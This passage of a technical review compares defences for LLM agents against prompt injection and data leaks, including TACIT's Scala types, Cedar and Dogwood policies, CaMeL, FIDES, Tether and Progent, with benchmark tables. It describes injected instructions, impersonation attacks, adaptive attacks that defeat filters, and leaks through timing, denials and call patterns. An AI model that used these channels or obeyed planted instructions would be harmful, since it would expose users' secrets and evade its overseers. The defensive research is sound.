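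This design works even if the model that runs the agent is entirely hostile, because that model never receives classified text and cannot run a program that fails the check. The company that hosts that model never receives the memo either. The legal team still has to trust the Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the system that runs the compiled code, and the second model. The second model must also keep no memory between calls, which the types do not check. Otherwise, the memo could resurface in an answer to a question about ordinary text.

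An administrator can set TACIT to use any model service that follows OpenAI's interface. If that service is hosted, `chat` will send the memo to it.

### Tests with planted secrets

Odersky and colleagues built a software project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents, and gave an agent 12 ordinary tasks. Some were simple, such as listing what the project's README describes, and others required working on secrets, such as summarising a confidential incident report. They paired each task with each of 10 injected instructions, such as a note in a code comment, a fake system message or a ready-made Scala program that reads the secrets. They also made 11 malicious requests, some of which impersonated an administrator. They ran these 131 trials on each of two models, once with the secrets in `Classified` and once with them as plain text. The table gives the share of trials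 in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Model | Trials | Classified | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with injections | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | All 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

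The perfect scores are expected, since a leaking program should not compile, so they are mainly evidence that the implementation has no obvious hole. The plain-text column shows that without the types, the results depend heavily on the model. Sonnet resisted every injection but complied with two of the 11 malicious requests, while MiniMax complied with eight. With only 11 requests, those two percentages are rough.

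The protection did not make the agents less useful. On the 120 trials with ordinary tasks, Sonnet completed 99.2% with classified secrets and 83.3% with plain text. MiniMax completed 90.0% with classified secrets and 88.3% with plain text. Sonnet's lower score on plain text may be an artefact, because it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

### The cost of writing Scala

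A second set of tests compared agents that wrote Scala with agents that made ordinary tool calls. τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over 10 runs.

| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, Scala | Retail, tool calls | Retail, Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8 | 45.2 | 53.3 | 57.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4 | 61.0 | 75.1 | 77.5 |
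| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 74.6 | 75.5 |

Scala did slightly better throughout. Odersky and colleagues credit the typed results and the compiler's error messages, which give a model clearer feedback than raw data does. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax solved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% with ordinary tools, or five fewer bugs with Scala. The customer-service tools return ordinary, unclassified values, so these results measure the effect of using Scala but not of hiding data from the agent.

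In the τ²-bench runs, between 0.32% and 7.93% of programs needed another attempt after the compiler rejected them, depending on the model and the task. These programs needed 1.06 to 1.39 attempts on average. Many errors were trivial, such as writing `$50` inside a text template, where Scala treats the dollar sign as the start of a variable name. Checking a program takes less than a second. The shared library is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each new set of tools needs a few hundred lines of type declarations.

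### AgentDojo and the argument with CaMeL

Odersky and colleagues also ported AgentDojo's four environments to TACIT. In the ported versions, most functions that read emails, files, web pages or reviews return `Classified` values, so the wrapper also keeps planted instructions out of the agent's prompt, as FIDES's variables do. The table compares the share of tasks completed with TACIT to the figures published for CaMeL.

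| Model | System | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.5-pro | CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 |
| gemini-2.5-pro | TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 |
| o4-mini-high | CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 |
| o4-mini-high | TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 |

AgentDojo counted one of roughly 1,900 injections against TACIT as a success. A user had asked the agent to book one hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and the attack counted because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer. The rules allowed public reviews to reach the user, so this is a fault in the scoring.

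The paper's description of TACIT's utility as comparable to CaMeL's is generous, since with o4-mini-high TACIT trails by 28.5 points on workspace tasks and 21 on Slack tasks. The only large gap in TACIT's favour is on travel tasks with gemini-2.5-pro, where CaMeL scores 1.4%, which looks like some kind of breakdown.

Odersky and colleagues argue that CaMeL is structurally weak because its marks disappear once a value enters the model's conversation as ordinary text. TACIT avoids this by never putting classified text there. The objection doesn't apply to CaMeL within a single request, because its planner finishes the program before any marked value exists. A later paper from the same EPFL group, discussed below, describes the planner in such designs as one that "never sees raw inputs".

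The objection is stronger when a conversation includes several requests. If CaMeL shows Dana the summary and the next plan starts from the transcript, the summary enters the planner's prompt without its label. SPA and TACIT both store earlier results in protected form to prevent this.

Odersky and colleagues also point out that TACIT lets the agent write recursive functions and define its own functions, which CaMeL's restricted Python does not. But TACIT's wrapper does not record where each value came from, as CaMeL does. If the agent reads the press kit as ordinary text, TACIT's types will not stop it from sending the kit to an address it contains. A payment to the false account number on the fraudulent invoice would also compile.

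### Where the types stop

TACIT limits what a program can reach, but an agent can still misuse anything within those limits. In the published interface, the agent's own program supplies the list of web hosts it requests access to. The legal team's `requestMail` should therefore check the requested recipients against the approved list before lending the capability.

The types don't check what external commands do. If the team lets the agent run Python, a Python script can open the memo and return it as ordinary text. TACIT's strict mode blocks file commands such as `cat`, but Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox. The agent's built-in tools can also bypass the types, as they can bypass a gateway, and lampepfl's page advises disabling them.

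The types do not prevent a pure function from taking longer for one secret than for another. For example, a closure could wait 10 seconds if the memo reports that the merger is going ahead, and the agent would learn about the merger from the delay.

The guarantee also depends on the language having no loopholes. *What's in the Box* (Xu, Bračevac et al., 2025) uses Lean to prove that, in a small mathematical model of capture checking, programs that pass the type check avoid the run-time errors the types exclude, and capabilities do not escape their scope. Several flaws in the guarantees of an earlier attempt to extend capture checking partly prompted this model. Nobody has yet proved that safe mode as a whole delivers what TACIT needs, and Scala's documentation still calls capture checking "highly experimental and unstable".

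Finally, a company needs a model that it trusts with its secrets. Without one, the agent can only process the memo with functions it writes without reading it. These could count the memo's words or search for a date, but they could not summarise it. If the trusted model is a weaker local one, its summaries will also be weaker, and the main agent has no way to notice.

### Code written after the memo is open

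The agent writes its closure before it knows what the memo contains, which is awkward if the right processing depends on the contents. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by letting a program contain the call `agent[T](task)`. When the program reaches that call, a model writes code for the task, and the compiler checks that the code produces a value of type `T` and uses only what is available at that point. If the check fails, the model receives the errors and tries again.

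The legal team could put such a gap inside `map`:

```
val summary = memo.map { text =>
  local.agent[String](s"Summarise this for the legal team: $text")
}
```

Here `local` is the trusted model. If the memo contains a table of share prices, that model can write code to total a column. The code can call only pure functions, so it cannot send the total anywhere. The hosted agent writes the surrounding program and never receives `text`.

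This flexibility makes LACUNA less reliable. On τ²-bench with deepseek-v4-flash, it solved 76.0% of 392 tasks, while the benchmark's own tool-calling agent solved 90.0%. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless call the two on par. With the smaller gemini-3.1-flash-lite, LACUNA solved 29.1% and the benchmark's agent 33.2%. The compiler rejected 22.4% of deepseek-v4-flash's programs on the retail tasks and 89% of gemini-3.1-flash-lite's on the harder telecom tasks. Both rates are far higher than in TACIT's runs, but the models and set-ups differ, so the gap may not come from LACUNA's design alone.

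On AgentDojo, LACUNA completed more tasks than TACIT in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 7 points, but eight injections succeeded. Zhao and colleagues attribute such failures to the limits of the approach, in which whoever writes the program decides which capabilities each gap receives. An attacker who steers the model can misuse any capability the task needs.

### Rules about kinds of capability

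A capture set names particular capabilities, such as `mail`. It cannot express "anything that stays inside the team" or "anything except the network". *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (Pham, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to express such groups using classifiers, tags arranged in a tree. Each capability carries one tag and also belongs to every category above that tag.

The legal team could define a category for capabilities whose effects only the team can observe, and put the notebook in it:

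```
trait TeamOnly extends Classifier, SharedCapability
class Notebook extends TeamOnly
```

The team could then add a second version of `map` that accepts functions of type `T ->{any.only[TeamOnly]} U`. A closure could save a note about the memo directly, and the compiler would still reject a closure that sends email. This is safe only if everything a program reads from the notebook comes back wrapped.

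The opposite form, `any.except[Network]`, would permit everything outside a category called `Network`. It would block any network capability that someone later adds to the category. But it would permit a new way of sending data that nobody had added, so a list of permitted kinds is safer for the memo.

Classifiers also correct the type of `Try`, which matters to TACIT. `Try` is the Scala feature that catches exceptions and turns them into values. Its old type marked the result as pure, even though code that opens the result can throw the original exception again. The new type records that `Try` keeps the capabilities related to exceptions and drops the rest, such as open files. Pham and colleagues proved their extended model safe in Lean, and their changes raised the share of Scala's standard library under capture checking from 66.7% to 81.7%.

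## What each method guarantees, costs and misses

The four methods differ in how much they check before allowing an action. The table compares them on the legal team's rules, assuming the assistant reads the memo before it writes to the journalist.

| | Per-request policy (Cedar) | Temporal policy (Dogwood) | Labels (FIDES, CaMeL) | Types (TACIT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it judges | One call | A call and the session's earlier calls | The values in a call | A whole program |
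| When | Before each call | Before each call | Before each call | Before the program runs |
| What the team must trust | The gateway, the login service and any data added to the request | The same, plus the session ID and the event history | The starting labels, the agent's loop or interpreter, and each tool's rule | The Scala compiler, TACIT's library and runtime, and the second model |
| Email with only the press kit | Allow | Deny | Allow | Allow |
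| Email with the memo added | Allow | Deny | Deny | Compile error, or the memo arrives redacted |
| Can the team analyse its rules in advance? | Yes, a solver covers every request | Not with Cedar's tools | Hard, because the rules are ordinary code | The compiler covers every run of a program, but not the team's settings |
| What the agent's builder must change | Send tool calls through a gateway | The same, plus a session ID on every call | Replace the planning loop | Have the agent write Scala, and switch off its other tools |

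SPA falls between labels and types, because it checks the labels of a whole plan before any tool runs.

Labels also need more computation than gateway rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares seven defences that work outside the model, and lists CaMeL as using 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an undefended agent. The overhead depends heavily on how often the planner runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both label designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for the CaMeL version, which plans once, and 29.6 times for the FIDES version, which sends the planner the full history at every step.

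Narisetty and colleagues also warn that FIDES, as deployed, treats unlabeled data as trusted. If nobody labeled the agency's press kit, it would pass every integrity check.

### The dispute between AWS and the TACIT researchers

Odersky and colleagues write that Cedar policies in AgentCore "offer little more than access lists" and force a company to coordinate two languages. In their example, the safety of an agent that summarises classified contracts depends on one step of its program having no side effects. They argue that no restriction on the agent's tools as a whole can express that requirement.

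AWS argues for a single checkpoint outside both the agent and its tools. Checks written into the agent's code are harder to bypass than instructions in a prompt, but in a large company they leave security logic scattered across many tools, where it is hard to audit. With a single checkpoint, an auditor can read the rules without reading the agent's code. Cedar also always gives identical requests the same decision, and a solver can analyse its rules mathematically.

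*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates two graphs that people often conflate. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to them, and the provenance graph records where content came from and where it can go. A sound decision about a tool call needs both. Cedar rules mostly use the delegation graph, while TACIT's types control movement through the provenance graph, so the two methods address different properties.

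Cedar can do more than an access list, which records who may use what. A Cedar rule in AgentCore can also cap a refund or require the customer number in a call to match the one in the user's token. TACIT needs rules of this kind because its types cannot compare a payment with a limit or a recipient with an approved list. Its library functions have to make those comparisons at run time.

The claim about side effects is correct, however, because the gateway receives tool calls and the model works on the memo between them. To control that work, a Cedar rule can at best forbid every outgoing tool, and a Dogwood rule can at best forbid them once the memo has entered the session. Both restrictions cover far more than the step that handles the memo, so they also block the clean press kit. Mondl and colleagues, who use Cedar for medical agents, describe its lack of memory as a limit on multi-turn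 work and plan to let policies refer to an agent's earlier steps.

Checking code in advance can miss leaks that depend on the model's instructions. Li and colleagues describe a mail tool whose code always sends whatever text the model gives it. With one set of written instructions, the model fills in a harmless template, but with another it copies a password into the message. They prove that a reviewer whose evidence cannot distinguish the two versions must keep checking the calls at run time. TACIT avoids this problem only because the model never receives the classified text. If a colleague saves the memo outside the classified folders, the compiler will accept any email about it.

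AWS's claims also have limits. A check at the gateway does not depend on how the agent works, but this is nearly as true of TACIT, which runs as an MCP server that an unmodified agent can connect to. With either one, the team has to remove the agent's other routes to the outside.

A policy check that runs independently of the agent helps much less when the agent's only tool is a command line. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent's per-call rules and a CaMeL-style control to an agent that writes shell commands. Neither measurably improved security across 200 test cases per arm, with five models. The result applies only to these adaptations of the two systems, but it is consistent with the problem AWS's Rex tries to solve, which is that one text argument can do almost anything.

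The audit claim is correct but limited. An auditor can tell from the rules who may receive email, and from the log that the engine allowed an email to the journalist, but someone has to read the email to find out that it contained the memo.

The mathematical analysis works for plain Cedar rules but not for Dogwood, where AWS added memory. However, rules with memory can still be analysed mathematically. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule engine for coding agents that tracks labels on files, with rules written in Lean, the proof checker that Cedar's developers used. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of a 24-rule policy for runs of any length, for example that data labelled "secret" never leaves the local network. A language model helped write the proofs, and Lean checked them. The proofs cover what the rules do with the labels, so they don't rule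 out leaks of a secret that starts with the wrong label.

### Channels that stay open

Even with correct rules, an assistant can reveal something through the way it behaves. Each method narrows some of these channels.

| Channel | Per-request policy | Temporal policy | Labels | Types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Open | Slower, if rules limit the rate of calls | Partly closed in CaMeL | Open |
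| Stopping or failing | Open | Rules can react to errors | Open in CaMeL | Failures wrapped, endless runs open |
| Denial messages | Reveal attributes | Can also reveal history | Reveal labels | Reveal types but not contents |
| Number and order of calls | Open | Limited by counting | Closed if checks include the label of the planner's context | Closed for wrapped data |
| Effects outside the boundary | Open | Narrower with Strands Box | Open | Open |

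Odersky and colleagues say TACIT does not try to control leaks through timing or termination. One program reveals little through a delay, but nothing limits the number of programs, so the leaks can add up. TACIT could hide delays by returning every result after the same fixed time, but every program would then take as long as the slowest one TACIT permits.

Failures can leak information in a similar way, because a plan that crashes partway never makes its later calls, and an outsider may notice that they are missing. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks in their own system, one through exceptions and one through indirect dependencies between values. TACIT wraps exceptions, but a program that never finishes produces no exception to wrap, and if the system stops the program after a time limit, the agent can see that it was stopped.

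An agent can learn about protected data from a denial. Under the legal team's read rule, an agent without clearance could request every document in the merger folder and learn from the refusals which ones are confidential. AgentCore's filtered tool list helps a little because it doesn't show the agent forbidden tools. Rules that depend on shared state leak more. If several agents draw on one budget, an agent can request smaller and smaller transfers until one goes through, and learn roughly how much the others have spent.

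Filters that compare an email's text with the secret leak the most through refusals, because a refusal confirms a guess, as with the filter on the buyer's name. A compiler error in TACIT depends on the program and its types, so it is the same whatever the memo contains. SPA's verdict on a plan depends on labels, so it has the same advantage. In general, a detailed explanation for a denial helps an honest agent correct itself but also gives a manipulated agent more information to exploit.

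Dogwood can limit how much an agent leaks through its choice of calls. In the earlier example of 64 permitted pages, a limit of three fetches lets the agent leak about 18 bits per session. That is enough for a four-digit code but far too little for a 128-bit key, though the limit resets with each new session. Surapani and colleagues name limits on accumulated effects as one of the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. Types prevent this kind of leak for the memo but not for data the agent holds as ordinary text.

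Each method also misses any effect that bypasses the boundary where it checks the rules. Tether narrows this gap for shell commands by running each one in a disposable copy of the file system. It holds back the command's network requests, uses the operating system's records to work out which files the command used, and makes the changes permanent only if the rules allow them. It also blocks some ways of moving data that those records would miss, such as shared memory. Some attacks can't be detected at this level, such as a harmful edit to a file that the agent is supposed to edit. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in another needed a judgement about meaning, which no rule engine can make.

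### Trackers that supply facts to a policy engine

Cedar can judge any fact that a program supplies, but it cannot find out which documents went into an email. A combined design leaves that to a tracker and keeps the decision in the policy. The tracker could tell Cedar whether the body of an email is public and, if not, who may read it:

```
action send_email appliesTo {
  principal: [Agent],
  resource: [Address],
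  context: { body_public: Bool, body_readers: Set<Address> }
};

permit (
  principal in Team::"legal",
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource in AddressList::"approved"
) when {
  context.body_public ||
  context.body_readers.contains(resource)
};
```

The clean press kit passes in either order, and the summary of the memo fails. This rule has to replace the old email rule, because Cedar needs only one true `permit` and the old one would still allow email to every approved address. If the tracker doesn't supply the labels, the new rule errors, and Cedar ignores it and denies the email. The earlier `read_confidential` rule was a `forbid`, so when its value was missing, Cedar ignored the rule and allowed the email. Cedar's solver could prove that allowed emails go only to people in `body_readers` unless the body is marked public, but the accuracy of the labels would still depend on the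 tracker.

On AgentCore, the tracker could be two interceptors. One would replace each document's text with a variable name before the result reaches the agent, as FIDES does. The other would put the text back into an outgoing call and add its label. The team would also have to provide a summarising tool, since the agent would no longer have the text.

Among built systems in Cedar's family, Strands Box comes closest to this design. Its shell records each file that a command reads or writes, and Dogwood rules apply to that record. The assistant might copy the memo into a draft and then try to upload the draft. Strands Box does not record which file a write came from, so Sistla and colleagues devised a Dogwood rule that blocks the upload by counting a command as a copy if it read the memo and wrote the draft.

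If the assistant copies the memo twice, through another file, the team needs another rule. With m kinds of copying and chains of up to k copies, the rules need

m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns. Three kinds of copying and chains of up to four already require 120. A broader rule could block the upload of any file the assistant wrote after reading the memo, but it would also block a fresh copy of the press kit. Programs that the built-in shell does not implement, such as the archiving tool `tar`, leave no file events at all.

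Tether stores a label with each file, so it doesn't need a growing list of patterns. Copying a file copies its label, so one rule about uploads applies however many times the file is copied. Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents to compare Tether with Auto Mode, a mode of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a model reviews proposed actions.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Ordinary runs blocked (of 1,590) |
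|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy in its instructions | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace every step. The researchers had also refined the policy on benchmark runs, which probably reduced the number of ordinary runs it blocked. But in 50 of the 74 ordinary runs that Tether blocked, the agent had tried to edit protected files that the task never mentioned, so many of those refusals were reasonable. Another 17 were blocked because of label creep, after commands such as a text search across the whole disk opened secret files they didn't need. A monitor that observes only system calls cannot detect that the agent had no use for those files.

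Other combined designs make different trades:

- *Kairos* (2026) labels everything the agent writes with the merged labels of everything it has read so far. The morning's summary would stay confidential in the afternoon session, but so would an unrelated note. A fixed policy decides first, and the system turns to a separate "oracle" after that.
- *APPA* combines labels with an event log in one engine. An agent and its sub-agents share the log but carry their own labels, so reading a secret in one sub-agent need not restrict the others.
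- *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) adds labels to typed agent programs. A sub-agent that reads untrusted text keeps its tools, and the labels limit which calls it may make afterwards. The dual-LLM pattern takes the tools away altogether.

Tallam proposes a layer around Cedar or Rego that also tracks the chain of delegation. Besides allowing or denying a call, it could pause the call or narrow its arguments. Tallam measured decision times in single-digit microseconds for the core of the engine, but has not tested the full design with a live agent.

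TACIT and Cedar could also work together. If TACIT's library functions sent their calls through the gateway, the compiler would keep the memo out of the email while Cedar checked Dana's role and the recipient. Putting the TACIT server behind the gateway would achieve less, because Cedar would receive each Scala program as a single text argument.

### Comparisons under the same attacks

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, ran adapted versions of Progent and CaMeL on the same 629 AgentDojo attacks:

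| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 3.8% | 53.6% | 60.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 31.0% | 29.9% |

Progent's rules apply to individual calls, which leaves the agent more freedom than CaMeL does but lets through some attacks that stay within the rules. For attacks that corrupt data instead of planting instructions, *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports success rates of 22.2% against Progent, 23.1% against CaMeL's normal setting and 0% against its strict setting.

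All these tests used attacks fixed in advance, which Narisetty and colleagues argue is misleading. They cite earlier work on twelve defences that filter text or train the model to resist injection. In the original reports, almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences, but most failed more than 90% of the time once attackers adapted to them. Defences that control actions from outside the model have had far less testing against attackers who adapt.

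Narisetty and colleagues ran Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments. They compared the benchmark's standard attack with one designed to influence the model that writes Progent's policies, the part of the system that does not follow fixed rules. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three runs.

| Environment | Undefended, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
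|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent held up against the adaptive attack, but the attack was weak. It succeeded less often overall than the standard attack, and the researchers suspect that softening the text for the policy model also made the agent less likely to follow it. The small model ignored every workspace attack even without a defense, so the comparison rests on the other two environments. In banking, adapting the attack nearly doubled its success rate, a rise of 1.8 points. The paper calls that rise "within one standard deviation", but both reported deviations are smaller (0.7 and 1.3).

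In this setting, the agent completed 45.2% of its tasks under attack without Progent and 27.1% with it, and Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers used the same small model to write the policies, while Progent's developers had used GPT-4o. This difference may explain part of the drop in completed tasks.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of ten defences. Its software revises planted text according to which attempts succeed, without access to the model or the defence. Against a GPT-4o-mini agent, this raised the success rate against one text filter, PIGuard, from 0% to 28.0%. With no defence, 52.4% of the adapted attacks succeeded, compared with 7.7% against Progent. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest drop in completed ordinary tasks with four of the five models. ROPE, which allows a sensitive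 argument only if its value traces back to the user, and Progent each reduced utility by at most 7 points.

Progent and ROPE also remained effective when users gave vague instructions, such as asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. Vague requests made the text filters much easier to defeat, because planted text could pass as ordinary content. For these requests, Progent often allowed only read-only tools, which blocked attacks but would also have stopped the agent from doing much of the list.

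Two smaller tests support the same pattern. In Li and colleagues' test, PACE stopped an adaptive attacker from achieving any of 30 goals outside the user's request, even in its looser configuration. Against Tether, an attacking model initially succeeded in 40% of its attempts, partly because the tracing missed some links between files. After three rounds of fixes, it succeeded in none of its attempts on ten tasks in a simple test environment.

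None of these experiments tested Cedar, Dogwood, FIDES or TACIT, four of the five systems in this section's first table, against an adaptive attacker. Sistla and colleagues wanted to include Dogwood with Strands Box, but its restricted shell could not run the benchmarks' programs. Progent is the closest substitute for Cedar, since both check the arguments of one call at a time.

The adaptive attacks also mostly tried to make agents take actions the user had not requested. Narisetty and colleagues say the next experiment should test an attack that uses only actions the agent already has permission to take. The press-kit attack uses only permitted actions.
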